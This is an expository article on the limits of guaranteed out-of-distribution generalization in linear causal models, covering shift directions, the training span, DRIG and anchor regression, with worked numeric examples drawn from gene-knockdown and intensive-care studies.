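# The impossibility of guaranteed generalization to shift directions absent from training

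## Predicting in new environments, and what a guarantee means

Out-of-distribution generalization is the problem of predicting well in settings where the data differ from the training data. For example, a predictor fitted to records from four hospitals may be used in a fifth, or one fitted to last year's experiments may be used to predict the result of a new experiment. Each hospital, year or experiment is an environment, meaning a setting that yields data from one distribution. Differences between the training environments give information about which relations are stable, and much of the field tries to use that information.

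In a gene knockdown experiment, for example, biologists suppress a single gene in living cells and then measure how active the other genes are. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) predict the activity of one gene, EIF1, from the activities of nine others. Their training data contain 11,485 control cells, with no gene suppressed, and 1,865 cells from ten knockdown experiments, one for each of the ten measured genes. The test data come from 50 other experiments that suppress genes outside those ten. What can anyone guarantee about the prediction errors in those 50 experiments before seeing them?

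In linear causal models, training data from varied environments can justify a bound on a predictor's error when the shifts seen in training become stronger. If a shift is in a direction absent from training, no method can guarantee a bound without a further assumption, however large the sample.

### A linear model of shifts

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, write the model in two lines. The covariates X (the measured quantities that go into the prediction) and the response Y satisfy

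X = A + η

Y = β*·X + ξ

Here η is the ordinary variation of the covariates, which has the same distribution in every environment. A is the shift that the environment adds. Its distribution changes across environments, and it is independent of η and ξ. In the reference environment, such as the control cells, A is zero. The vector β* holds the causal coefficients of the covariates. If an intervention raises the first covariate by one unit and leaves the others unchanged, the response Y rises by the first entry of β*. ξ contains everything else that affects Y.

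These equations don't require η and ξ to be independent. The model represents hidden confounding, in which an unobserved variable influences both the covariates and the response, as a correlation between η and ξ. For example, the stage of a cell's division cycle might raise the expression of both a covariate gene and EIF1. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the linear fit with the smallest average squared error on the pooled training data, then attributes some of the confounder's effect to the covariates, so its weights differ from β*.

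*Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) gives an example that can be worked by hand. There is one covariate, X, with a causal coefficient of 2. The noise terms η in X and ξ in Y each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. In the reference environment, the best linear prediction of Y is 2.5X. The causal effect contributes 2 to this coefficient, and the other 0.5 arises because a high X tends to come with a high ξ. If an intervention adds an independent shift with mean square s to X, the mean square of X grows to 1 + s, but its covariance with ξ stays at 0.5 because the shift is unrelated to ξ. The best coefficient therefore falls to 2 + 0.5/(1 + s), which is 2.25 at s = 1 and 2.05 at s = 9.

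So the relation of Y to X changes even though nobody intervened on the mechanism that produces Y. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that an intervention on the covariates does not change the distribution of Y given both X and the hidden variable, but may change the distribution of Y given X alone. This makes the problem harder than covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation of Y to X does not.

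With the weight 2.5, learned in the reference environment, the expected squared error is 0.75 + 0.25s. With the causal weight 2, it is 1 at every s. The reference fit is better when s is below 1 and worse when s is above 1, and its error grows without limit, reaching 25.75 at s = 100. Causal coefficients keep the error stable across shifts but give a larger error when little has changed.

### Direction and strength

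With one covariate, a shift has only a size and a sign, but with two it also has a direction. Most of the argument that follows depends on the distinction between size and direction. Suppose the covariates are the activities of genes 1 and 2. An experiment that lowers gene 1 by one unit moves the data by (−1, 0). A more effective version moves them by (−3, 0), which is the same direction at three times the strength. An experiment that lowers gene 2 by a tenth of a unit moves them by (0, −0.1). This shift is very weak, but its direction is entirely new if all earlier experiments lowered only gene 1. Lowering both genes by one unit, (−1, −1), is partly new because it also moves gene 2.

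A new experiment does not necessarily shift the covariates in a new direction. The test knockdowns in the EIF1 study target genes outside the measured ten, but their effects on the nine covariates may well be combinations of shifts that the training knockdowns already produced. Kostin and colleagues used similar data to set up a harder case, where the test shifts do point in directions absent from training. They predict a gene from three covariate genes, train on unperturbed cells plus 20 cells from the knockdown of one covariate, and then test partly or wholly on cells from the knockdowns of the other two.

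### The robustness set and the minimax predictor

No predictor is safe against every possible test distribution, so any guarantee must be limited to a specified set of them, called the robustness set. In the linear model, a matrix M can describe this set, which contains every test distribution whose shift A has a mean square of at most u·Mu along each direction u. In the two-gene example, suppose that the training shifts moved only gene 1, with a mean square of 1. If M has γ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the set allows shifts of gene 1 with a mean square of up to γ, and no shifts of gene 2. Replacing the zero in the bottom right corner with γ′ also allows shifts of gene 2, with a mean square of up to γ′. From here on, γ is the squared strength of test shifts in directions that training contained, relative to the training shifts, and γ′ is the squared strength in directions that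 it did not.

The robust risk of a predictor is its largest expected squared error over the robustness set. For a linear predictor with weights β, Kostin and colleagues give it in closed form:

(β* − β)·(Σ + M)(β* − β) + 2(β* − β)·c + σ²

where Σ is the covariance matrix of η, c is the vector of covariances between η and ξ, and σ² is the variance of ξ. The formula follows from writing the prediction error as (β* − β)·(A + η) + ξ and squaring it. M enters in one place only, as (β* − β)·M(β* − β). A shift thus harms a predictor through the gap between the predictor's weights and the causal coefficients along the direction of the shift, and through nothing else. Where the gap is zero, a shift of any strength does no damage. Where it is not, the damage is the squared gap times the squared strength.

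The minimax predictor is the one with the smallest robust risk, and its weights are β* + (Σ + M)⁻¹c. When M is zero, these are the weights of the best fit in the reference environment. As M grows in every direction, the second term shrinks and the weights approach β*. Values in between give a compromise. In the one-covariate example, the minimax weight for shifts with a mean square up to 1 is 2.25, and its worst error is 0.875. The reference fit and the causal weight both have a worst error of 1 over the same set. Anchor regression, covered in a later section, minimizes a risk of this kind with M built from the training shifts.

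### What counts as a guarantee

The closed form contains β*, c and σ², none of which is observed directly. Sometimes the training distributions still determine the robust risk, so it can be computed and minimized. In other cases, several models are observationally equivalent, meaning that they fit the training distributions equally well, but they give different errors under a new shift.

A guarantee here is a bound on error that holds for every model consistent with the training distributions. Kostin and colleagues define a predictor's worst-case robust risk as its largest robust risk under any of these observationally equivalent models. This value is the best bound anyone can guarantee for the predictor, unless it is infinite, in which case no bound can be guaranteed.

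Christiansen and colleagues set a stricter standard. Under their definition, a training distribution admits generalization to a class of interventions when, for any tolerance ε, a single prediction function has worst-case error within ε of the lowest achievable under every model that shares the training distribution. A predictor can have a finite bound and still fail this test, because the best predictor may differ between candidate models. The difference matters later, when added assumptions restore a finite bound without revealing the true model. The weaker standard is the relevant one for the impossibility claim, since a predictor that fails it has no bound at all.

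Both standards exclude luck. Go back to the reference environment with its best weight of 2.5, and suppose that the data are Gaussian. They look exactly the same if the causal coefficient really is 2.5, ξ has variance 0.75 and there is no confounding. In that world the weight 2.5 has an error of 0.75 under every shift, however strong. Someone who used it would do very well in new environments, and would have had no grounds for expecting to. (That ambiguities of this sort survive any choice of method is the subject of a later proof.)

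Good test results are not a guarantee either. The best method of Yang and colleagues, which combines two penalties on instability, kept its mean squared error at or below 0.681 in all 50 test experiments. These tests were demanding because they were the 50 experiments in which a linear fit to the control cells alone did worst. But the results put no limit on the method's error in other experiments.

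*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) aims for a low average error over unseen environments and explicitly gives up protection against the worst case. This is sensible when new environments resemble fresh draws from the population that produced the old ones. But a model with a low average error can still fail badly in one hospital out of a hundred. A low average is also little help when the next change is of a kind that the population of past environments never included.

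### Why the question assumes unlimited data

A predictor can fail in a new environment because the training sample was too small to estimate the training distributions accurately, or because those distributions do not determine the answer. More cells from the same experiments solve only the first problem. To separate the two, Kostin and colleagues assume that every training distribution is known exactly and ask what follows. A quantity is identified if the training distributions determine it uniquely, which means that enough data would reveal it. If no bound exists even when these distributions are known exactly, neither more data from the same environments nor a better algorithm can provide one. A new environment or a new assumption could help. Finite samples only add further error.

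The EIF1 data provide a rough practical counterpart. Yang and colleagues held the training sample at about 5,000 cells and varied only the number of knockdown experiments represented in it. For pooled OLS, the worst mean squared error over the test experiments averaged 1.113 with no knockdown experiments, 1.113 with one, and 0.821 with all ten. Since the number of cells hardly changed, the gain came from the greater variety of experiments. The pooled OLS figures are cleaner evidence than those for the specialized methods because pooled OLS has no tuning parameter, while the experimenters chose the specialized methods' settings by looking at test error.

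### Distance from the training data, or shifts of a given structure

Distributionally robust optimization, an older and more widely used way to choose the robustness set, usually protects against every distribution within some distance ρ of the training distribution. The distance may be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to travel. Such a ball limits the size of a shift without specifying how the shift arises, so the user doesn't need a causal model. But real shifts tend to be large in a few directions and small in the rest. Shen and colleagues describe test environments that lie further and further from the training data along one line. A ball that reaches the furthest of them also includes many distributions that will never occur, which makes the predictor needlessly cautious, especially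 with many covariates. A smaller ball leaves out shifts that matter. A structured set can extend far in some directions and hardly at all in others, but it depends on the structure being right.

In the linear model, a Wasserstein ball is guaranteed to cover small covariate shifts in new directions only if we assume a limit on their effect on the response. A constant shift a moves the covariates X by a and the response Y by β*·a, so the joint distribution moves a Wasserstein distance equal to the length of the vector (a, β*·a). If the causal coefficients along a are unknown and could be large, even a small shift in the covariates can move the joint distribution outside any ball chosen in advance.

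The structure behind a guarantee need not be a causal model. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) uses two training environments and assumes only that means and variances are finite. Its robustness set contains every distribution whose second moments (the average squares and products of the variables) stay below the average of the two environments plus a multiple of the difference between them. The paper gives the exact worst error over this set for any linear predictor, and this error grows linearly with the multiplier. The bound is guaranteed only within the set, and the theorem does not establish whether next year's experiment will fall inside it. The set also allows no extra movement along a direction of the covariates in which the two environments do not differ, however large the multiplier.

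## Finding which shift directions the training data contain

The training span S consists of all linear combinations of the shift directions present in the training environments. An analyst can compute it from the covariates alone. Since the shift A is independent of the ordinary variation η, an environment's covariance matrix equals the covariance of η plus the covariance of A. Subtracting the reference environment's covariance matrix, which is that of η alone, leaves the covariance of A.

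### The procedure

Kostin and colleagues define S through the means and covariances of the shifts. The computation has four steps.

1. Choose a reference environment and subtract its mean from the covariates in every environment.
2. For each other environment e, compute the mean μₑ of the covariates, and the difference Σₑ between the environment's covariance matrix and the reference's.
3. Form the matrix Σₑ + μₑμₑᵀ, where the entry of μₑμₑᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th entry of μₑ times the j-th. For any direction u of length one, u·(Σₑ + μₑμₑᵀ)u is the mean square of the shift along u.
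4. Add up these matrices. The range of the sum, meaning all the vectors that the matrix can produce by multiplying another vector, is S. The rank of the sum is the number of dimensions of S.

Skipping the first step, centring, can create a false direction. Suppose the reference mean is (0, 0, 1) and another environment's mean is (1, 0, 1), so only the first covariate has moved. The difference between the outer products of the two uncentred means has rank two, and its range includes the direction of the third covariate, which did not move.

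A shift direction describes how all the covariates move, including those that an intervention affects indirectly. If gene 1 activates gene 2, an experiment that suppresses gene 1 may move the data by (−1, −0.5, 0). S then contains that vector and its multiples, but neither (1, 0, 0) nor (0, 1, 0).

### Four environments, two directions

Suppose a dataset has three covariates and four environments with the same covariance matrix. Relative to the reference environment, the other three have mean shifts of (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The sum in step 4 has the rows (6, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so its rank is two. S consists of all vectors whose third entry is zero.

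The shift (3, −2, 0) lies in S because it equals 5 × (1, 0, 0) − 2 × (1, 1, 0), even though no training environment lowered the second covariate. The shift (0, 0, 1) lies outside S.

A mean shift μ changes the mean response by β*·μ. Suppose the mean response in the three shifted environments is 2, 4 and 5 units above the reference. Then the first causal coefficient is 2 and the second is 3, so the shift (3, −2, 0) will not change the mean response. These data don't determine the third coefficient. The environment with the shift (2, 0, 0) adds no direction, but it allows a check of linearity, because under a linear relation its mean response must move exactly twice as far as in the first environment.

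### Why shifts in variance count

A fifth environment could leave all three means unchanged but add an independent random disturbance with variance 4 to the third covariate. Its matrix would have a 4 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. The sum would then have rank three, so S would contain every direction.

A variance shift counts because it also reveals causal coefficients. The disturbance passes through the third covariate to the response, so it raises the covariance between that covariate and the response by 4 times the third causal coefficient. If the covariance rises by 6, the coefficient is 1.5. Hidden confounding contributes the same amount to the covariance in both environments, so it cancels in the difference. In general, the vector of covariances between X and Y changes by Σₑβ*, which determines β* along every direction in the range of Σₑ.

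The number of environments an analyst needs depends on whether the shifts change only means or also variances. If m shifted environments differ from the reference only in their means, they give at most m directions, and fewer if some shifts are combinations of others. A single variance shift can give many directions. In Shen and colleagues' example with two covariates and one shifted environment, the rank is one if both covariates shift only in their means. If their variances also change, the rank is generally two, except when the disturbance moves both covariates in a fixed ratio. If the intervention reaches only the first covariate, the rank is one even if that covariate's variance changes.

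The intensive care data have 31 covariates, and the training environments are four regions of the United States. The differences between the four regional means span at most three directions, so any further shift directions have to come from differences in the covariances.

### What DRIG proves

DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), the method that Shen and colleagues propose, uses both kinds of shift. It chooses the weights β that minimize

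R₀(β) + γ · Σ ωₑ(Rₑ(β) − R₀(β))

where Rₑ is the expected squared error in environment e, R₀ is the error in the reference environment, and the ωₑ are environment weights that add up to one. With γ = 0 this is the least-squares fit to the reference environment, and with γ = 1 it is pooled OLS. Larger values penalize any predictor whose error rises when the environment changes.

When shifts act only on the covariates, the closed form for the robust risk explains why this works. The excess error Rₑ − R₀ equals (β* − β)·(Σₑ + μₑμₑᵀ)(β* − β), so the DRIG objective is the robust risk for a matrix M equal to γ times the weighted average of the training matrices from step 3.

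The theorem also allows shifts that act on the response or on hidden variables. In a linear structural model, DRIG minimizes the largest expected squared error over a set of test disturbances. The set contains every disturbance whose mean-square matrix is at most the reference environment's matrix plus γ times the weighted average excess of the training environments' matrices over it. Raising γ extends the set only along directions in the range of this average excess matrix.

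Anchor regression scales up only the part of the excess that comes from the means. With two environments, that part has at most two dimensions, or one if the reference mean is zero, regardless of the number of covariates. DRIG's set can extend in every direction if the second environment raises the variance in every direction. But extra variance along a direction that the mean shifts already cover enlarges DRIG's set without adding a direction. If the environments differ only in their means, the two methods coincide. Shen and colleagues take DRIG's lower worst-case error on gene knockdowns as a sign that knockdowns change variances as well as means.

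The theorem requires the reference environment's mean-square matrix to be no larger than any other environment's in every direction. An analyst can check this by computing the matrix of average squares and products of the covariates and response in each environment, subtracting the reference's matrix from each of the others, and looking for negative eigenvalues. In the additive model, an unshifted environment always passes, because an independent shift can only add spread. A negative eigenvalue too large to be sampling noise means that the reference is shifted or that some change does not act additively. An example of a non-additive change is a treatment protocol that reduces the variance of blood pressure by holding it within a narrow range.

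Shen and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the single reference with a group of weakly shifted environments. Every environment outside the group must then have larger second moments than those inside it, and the average excess over each member must not be negative in any direction. The robustness result also needs a condition on which member of the group gives the smallest error. The single-reference condition fails in their intensive care data.

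### When no environment is unshifted

When the environments are hospitals or years, often none of them is a natural candidate for the unshifted one. Kostin and colleagues then pick one as the reference and measure the others relative to it. Any choice is valid, though they recommend the environment with the smallest total variance. The choice changes what the guarantee covers, because the test distribution must be a shifted version of the reference environment.

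The relative matrices can now be negative in some directions, so they may cancel when summed. Suppose the third covariate has variance 2 in the reference, 3 in one environment and 1 in another. The differences from the reference, 1 and −1, sum to zero although the environments differ. Kostin and colleagues therefore combine the ranges of the separate matrices. Cancellation can also happen within one matrix. If the mean moves by 1 and the variance falls by 1 along the same direction, the mean square does not change. Treating differences in means and covariances separately avoids this problem, and each kind of difference still gives its own equation for β*.

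Berarducci and colleagues' method needs no unshifted environment. It replaces the negative eigenvalues of the difference between its two environments with their absolute values. This leaves unchanged the set of directions along which the environments do not differ.

### Where the computation goes wrong

Many environments can contain few shift directions. Ten clinics whose patients differ only in age provide one direction, and so would a hundred. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on up to six intensive care databases with about 300,000 patients, using 100 to 200 covariates for each task. If the database is the only environment label, differences in means provide at most five directions, however many patients the databases include.

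Sampling noise causes the opposite error. Two samples from the same distribution never have exactly the same mean and covariance, so the estimated matrix almost always has full rank if the samples are large enough to compute it. Taken at face value, it would put every direction in S. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives a formula for the error in averages within an environment. The square of the estimated mean exceeds the square of the true mean by σ²/n on average, where σ² is the variance and n is the sample size. The paper applies this to prediction residuals, but the same arithmetic holds for a covariate. With 20 cells from a knockdown and a covariate of variance 1, the average excess is 0.05, which is larger than the 0.04 that a true shift of 0.2 contributes when squared.

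The analyst therefore has to decide which small eigenvalues to treat as zero. Kostin and colleagues note that S can be estimated consistently if the rank of each shift is known, as with pure mean shifts, or if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. One way to set the cut-off is to repeat the computation on random subsamples of the reference environment, matched in size to the other environments, and keep only the eigenvalues larger than those from the subsamples. Setting the cut-off too high discards directions that the training data did cover, while setting it too low yields a guarantee that the data do not support.

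A large shift can also look weak if it is rare. In an example by Londschien, nine tenths of the training data have shifts of (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the rest have shifts of (0, 3) or (0, −3). The mean squared shift is 0.9 in both directions. The rank is correct, but the rare shift has a squared size of 9, ten times the mean, so covering it requires a γ of at least 10.

Finally, the coding of the anchor can leave out a source of variation. An anchor is an observed variable from outside the system, such as an environment label, that causes the training shifts. If its effect is linear, an anchor with q components gives at most q directions of mean shift. The year of admission gives one direction if the analyst enters it as a single number, and up to 15 if the analyst enters it as 16 separate categories. If the analyst records the hospital but omits the year, the model treats any drift over time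 as ordinary variation.

Berarducci and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with two covariates and two environments. One environment disturbs the mean and variance of the first covariate, and the other disturbs those of the second. They gave anchor regression a single anchor, coded 0 or 1 for the environment. As its penalty grows, this version imposes one restriction, that the average prediction error must be the same in both environments. One restriction cannot determine two coefficients, and the weights did not converge to the causal ones. Their own method, which uses all the second moments of the same data, did approach the causal weights.

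Merging environments similarly causes methods based on means to lose shift directions. In their analysis of gene expression, the same authors combined knockdowns of four genes into one environment, which has a single mean and so a single direction of mean shift. In the additive model, however, the differences among the four knockdowns remain as extra covariance within the merged environment, so a method that uses second moments loses none of the directions.

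The evidence from real data is less clear. Londschien and colleagues compared four anchors: the database label; that label combined with admission type, insurance, ward and year; the patient's diagnosis codes; and the patient's identity. For each anchor, some γ above 1 reduced the error of linear anchor regression on three databases left out of training. This held even for diagnosis codes, which are not a cause from outside the system because hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay. A poorly chosen anchor may therefore still help, but lower prediction error does not establish which shift directions each anchor captured.

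### Splitting a proposed shift

Once S is known, an analyst can check any proposed shift a by projecting it onto S. If the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for S, the part of a inside S is UUᵀa and the part outside is a − UUᵀa. In the example with four environments, the shift (3, −2, 0.5) splits into (3, −2, 0) inside S and (0, 0, 0.5) outside. The inside part requires a large enough γ, and the outside part requires a further assumption.

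Checking that each covariate varied in training does not show that a new shift lies in S. Suppose there are two covariates and every training shift was a multiple of (1, 1). A new shift of (2, 0) moves only the first covariate, which moved in every training environment. But this shift is the sum of two parts of equal length, (1, 1) inside S and (1, −1) outside it. Changing the units of the covariates does not affect whether the outside part is zero, but it does affect that part's length, so calling the part small makes sense only if the covariates are on comparable scales.

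Kostin and colleagues split a whole robustness set in the same way, writing its matrix M as γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ, where the range of M_seen lies in S and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors outside S. This form has no cross terms between the two parts, but a single shift with a part s inside S and a part r outside it does produce them. The matrix 2ssᵀ + 2rrᵀ is large enough to cover that shift, but it doubles both mean squares. If nothing is known about where new shifts will point, R has to cover every direction perpendicular to S.

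Berarducci and colleagues compared the second moments of 417 unseen knockdown environments in their gene expression data with their robustness set. By their approximate classification, 121 environments fell within the set for γ = 0, another 77 fell within the set for their selected value, γ = 1.93, and the remaining 219 fell outside. An environment can fall outside because its shift is too strong, because it shifts in a new direction, or because the response changed in some other way. The count does not separate these cases, and a larger γ would bring only the first kind into the set.

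### What unlabelled test covariates reveal

An analyst can calculate the shift to be split from the new environment's covariates before any responses are available. Shen and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to predict patients' heart rates 48 hours after admission to intensive care. The new patients' covariates are available immediately. As with a training environment, the analyst subtracts the reference's mean and covariance from the new hospital's. These differences give the direction and strength of the covariate shift, but if the direction is new, they don't show how the shift affects the response.

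DRIG-A, a variant of DRIG, uses such data to choose γ and the environment weights. It starts from the reference's second-moment matrix, adds weighted excesses from the training environments, and picks the nonnegative weights that bring the total closest to the second moments of the test covariates. It needs no test responses. When there are far fewer environments than covariates, even the best weights may give a poor match. The remaining mismatch could come from a new direction, or from known directions in proportions that the weights cannot reproduce, so the analyst still needs the split to tell these cases apart.

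A shift that acts on the response alone does not change the distribution of the covariates, provided that the response does not influence any of them. Suppose the new hospital measures the outcome with an instrument that reads two units too high. Every covariate has the same distribution as before, so the estimated shift is zero and has no component outside S. But the expected squared error of a predictor whose errors previously averaged zero rises by 4. Detecting this change requires responses from the new hospital.

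If the response does influence a covariate, the shift becomes visible but is easy to misinterpret. In one simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, the second covariate equals minus the response plus noise. Raising the response by one unit therefore lowers that covariate by one unit, but a direct intervention on the covariate could do the same. The two cases require different predictions and cannot be distinguished from the covariates alone.

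## Extending the guarantee to stronger shifts in the same directions

An analyst can pick a maximum strength for the part of a new shift that lies inside S, then use the training distributions alone to compute a linear predictor's largest error over all strengths up to that maximum. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Anchor regression* for directions in which the training environments differ in their means. Their method adds a penalty to least squares. The penalized training loss equals the largest error over a set of shifts, which can include shifts far stronger than any in training.

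### A loss in two parts

The residual of a predictor with weights β is the response minus the prediction, Y − β·X. In environment e it has a mean μₑ and a variance σₑ², which both depend on β. Anchor regression chooses the β that minimizes

Σ wₑσₑ² + γ Σ wₑμₑ²

where wₑ is the share of the training data that comes from environment e. The first part measures the scatter of the residuals within environments, and the second measures how far the environment averages are from zero. Before fitting, the analyst centres the covariates and the response so that their overall training means are zero. For an anchor A that is not a set of labels, such as a date entered as a number, the loss becomes

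E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

where r is the residual and P_A r is its best linear prediction from A.

At γ = 0 the loss includes only the scatter within environments, so the fit is the same as least squares after subtracting each environment's mean from the covariates and the response. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor. At γ = 1 the two parts of the loss add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the fit is OLS. As γ goes to infinity, the method brings the environment averages of the residual as close to zero as it can, and the fit approaches two-stage least squares, the standard estimator for instrumental variables. An instrument is an anchor that affects the response only through the covariates. If the anchor is an instrument and moves the covariates in every direction, the limit is the vector of causal coefficients β*.

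To compute the estimate, the analyst multiplies the environment means of the covariates and the response by √γ, leaves the deviations from those means unchanged, and runs OLS on the altered data. With γ = 5, environment means of −1 and 1 become −2.24 and 2.24. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest thinking of the altered data as artificial interventional data, in which the environments lie further apart than in the original data.

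### Why the training loss is a worst-case error

The theorem rests on a linear model of the covariates X, the response Y and any hidden variables H:

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA

The matrix B holds the effects of the variables on one another, and ε is noise with mean zero. The earlier linear model used A for the shift, but here A is the anchor and the shift is MA. Each column of the shift matrix M lists how one component of the anchor affects the covariates, the response and the hidden variables. A test environment replaces MA with a new shift v that is independent of ε, and leaves B and the distribution of ε unchanged.

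Write K for M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ, the matrix of mean squares and products of the training shifts. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that, for every β, the anchor loss equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v with

vvᵀ ⪯ γK

The symbol ⪯ means that (u·v)² is at most γ u·Ku for every vector u, so the square of the new shift along any direction is at most γ times the mean square of the training shifts along that direction.

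1. Solve the model for its variables, which gives (X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + MA), where I is the identity matrix. The residual is a linear combination of these variables, so it equals w·ε + w·MA for some vector w that depends on β and B.
2. Split the residual by the anchor. Because ε has mean zero and is independent of A, the mean residual given A is w·MA, and the rest is w·ε. The anchor loss is therefore E[(w·ε)²] + γ w·Kw.
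3. Replace MA with v. The residual becomes w·ε + w·v. Its two terms are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)².
4. Apply the condition on v with u = w. It gives (w·v)² ≤ γ w·Kw, so the test error cannot exceed the anchor loss. The shift v = √γ Kw/√(w·Kw) satisfies the condition and makes the two equal. (If w·Kw is zero, no shift in the set changes the error at all.)

Bühlmann's review *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes the result as an exact duality between a regularized training risk and a worst-case risk. This is useful in practice because the loss contains only quantities that the training distributions determine, so nobody has to estimate B, M or β*.

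The equality also holds for every β, not just the one that minimizes the loss. An analyst can therefore fit a predictor by any method and compute its exact worst error by evaluating the loss at its weights and the γ of interest. This γ can differ from the one used to fit the weights.

The same theorem holds for random shifts, with E[vvᵀ] in place of vvᵀ. Londschien also shows that ε and A need only be uncorrelated, so the noise level can differ between training environments. The bound then assumes that the test environment has the average noise of the training data. If a new hospital's measurements are noisier than that average, the error there can exceed the bound even without a shift in the mean.

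### The set grows but keeps its directions

Suppose u is perpendicular to every column of M. Then u·Ku is zero, and the condition on v reduces to (u·v)² ≤ 0 at every γ, so no shift in the set has any component along u. Within the span of M, the set is an ellipsoid whose axes scale with √γ, so quadrupling γ doubles their lengths. As γ goes to infinity, the ellipsoid fills the span of M (provided that E[AAᵀ] is invertible), but it never contains a shift outside that span. If the shifts act only on the covariates, the span of M corresponds to the part of S that comes from differences in means.

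In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a single anchor pushes one covariate by 1 and a hidden variable by 2. The set then contains only pushes of the form (s, 2s), with s² at most γ. Raising γ lengthens this line segment without widening it, so a push to the covariate alone stays outside the set at every γ. Adding a second, independent anchor that pushes only the covariate turns the segment into an ellipse, which covers any given combination of the two pushes when γ is large enough. Adding more anchors is not always better, because protecting against shifts that never occur raises the error on those that do.

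### One covariate, worked in full

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the model

X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

The anchor A is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden confounder H and the variables ε_X and ε_Y are independent and standard normal, and the causal coefficient is 1.

A predictor with weight b has the residual (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y. Its anchor loss is

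γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The weight is 2 at γ = 0, 1.67 for OLS, 1.29 at γ = 5, and 1, the causal coefficient, in the limit. In a test environment that replaces A with a fixed shift t, the expected squared error is

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

| Fit | Weight b | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 1.8 | t = √5 | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
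|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 12.00 | 28.00 | 103.00 |
| γ = 1 (OLS) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 7.22 | 14.33 | 47.67 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.76 | 6.06 | 12.18 |
| γ → ∞ (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The training shifts have a mean square of 1, so γ = 5 protects against |t| up to √5, about 2.24. Over that range, the γ = 5 fit has a worst error of 4.43, the lowest any weight can achieve. The worst error for OLS is 5.44. The causal weight has an error of 5 at every shift, which is higher than 4.43 because it also protects against much larger shifts outside the range.

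The error of the γ = 5 fit keeps rising along the same parabola when |t| passes √5, and it stays below the causal weight's error until |t| reaches about 3.46. Its worst error for shifts up to 10 is 12.18, which is the anchor loss of its weight, 1.29, at γ = 100.

The causal weight is the safe limit here only because the anchor acts on X. If the anchor instead acts on the hidden variable, so that H = A + ε_H, with ε_H standard normal, and X = H + ε_X, the mean residual at shift t is (3 − b)t. The causal weight of 1 then has an error of 4t² + 5, while a weight of 3 has an error of 5 at every t, and the anchor regression weight approaches 3 as γ grows. The guarantee covers shifts that enter the system where the training shifts did, and it does not require the resulting weights to be causal.

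### Why strength extrapolates

In the model with the anchor on X, OLS leaves a mean residual of −0.67 in the environment with A = 1. A shift three times as strong triples the mean residual to −2, which adds 4 to the expected squared error. The scatter within environments adds 3.22, giving the total of 7.22 in the table. Both the −0.67 and the 3.22 can be measured from the training data, and the calculation does not use the causal coefficient, which is 1.

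Step 3 of the proof gives the general reason. A shift v changes the mean residual by w·v, which is linear in v, so measuring the change at one nonzero strength determines it at every other strength in the same direction. The scatter term does not depend on v. If the relation between the covariates and the response is curved, tripling the shift need not triple the change in the mean residual, and the argument fails.

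Linearity also lets the analyst combine directions. In the earlier example with four environments, the shifts (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) raised the mean response by 2, 4 and 5, omitting the third covariate, which never moved. A predictor with weights 2.5 and 2 has mean residuals of −0.5, −1 and 0.5 in the three shifted environments. The new shift (3, −2) equals 5 × (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 1), so its mean residual must be 5 × (−0.5) − 2 × 0.5 = −3.5. This adds 12.25 to the squared error, compared with at most 1 in any training environment.

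The guarantee extends to shifts of unlimited strength if some β makes the mean residual zero in every training environment. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for such a β, the residual has the same distribution under every shift in the span of M. One can check whether such a β exists. For instance, if two environments shift a single covariate by 1 and 2 and raise the mean response by 2 and 5, no single weight makes both mean residuals zero. In that case, the bound is still finite at each γ, but for every predictor it rises without limit as γ grows.

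A second check compares the fits at the two ends of the path, at γ = 0 and in the limit. If they agree, the fits at all values of γ agree. If the mean residuals can also reach zero, this common fit has the same error under every shift in the span as it has in training, and robustness to these shifts does not increase the training error. In the worked example, the two fits are 2 and 1, and they differ because of the hidden confounder.

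### How large a γ a given shift needs

The training data may cover the direction of a shift inside the span strongly or barely. The smallest γ that covers a shift v is v·K⁻¹v. In the example with four environments, if we weight all four equally and measure their shifts from the reference environment, K has the rows (1.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25).

| Shift | Occurred in training? | γ needed |
|---|---|---|
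| (1, 0) | yes | 0.8 |
| (2, 0) | yes | 3.2 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 4 |
| (3, 0.5) | no | 6 |
| (3, 0) | no | 7.2 |
| (3, −2) | no | 36 |

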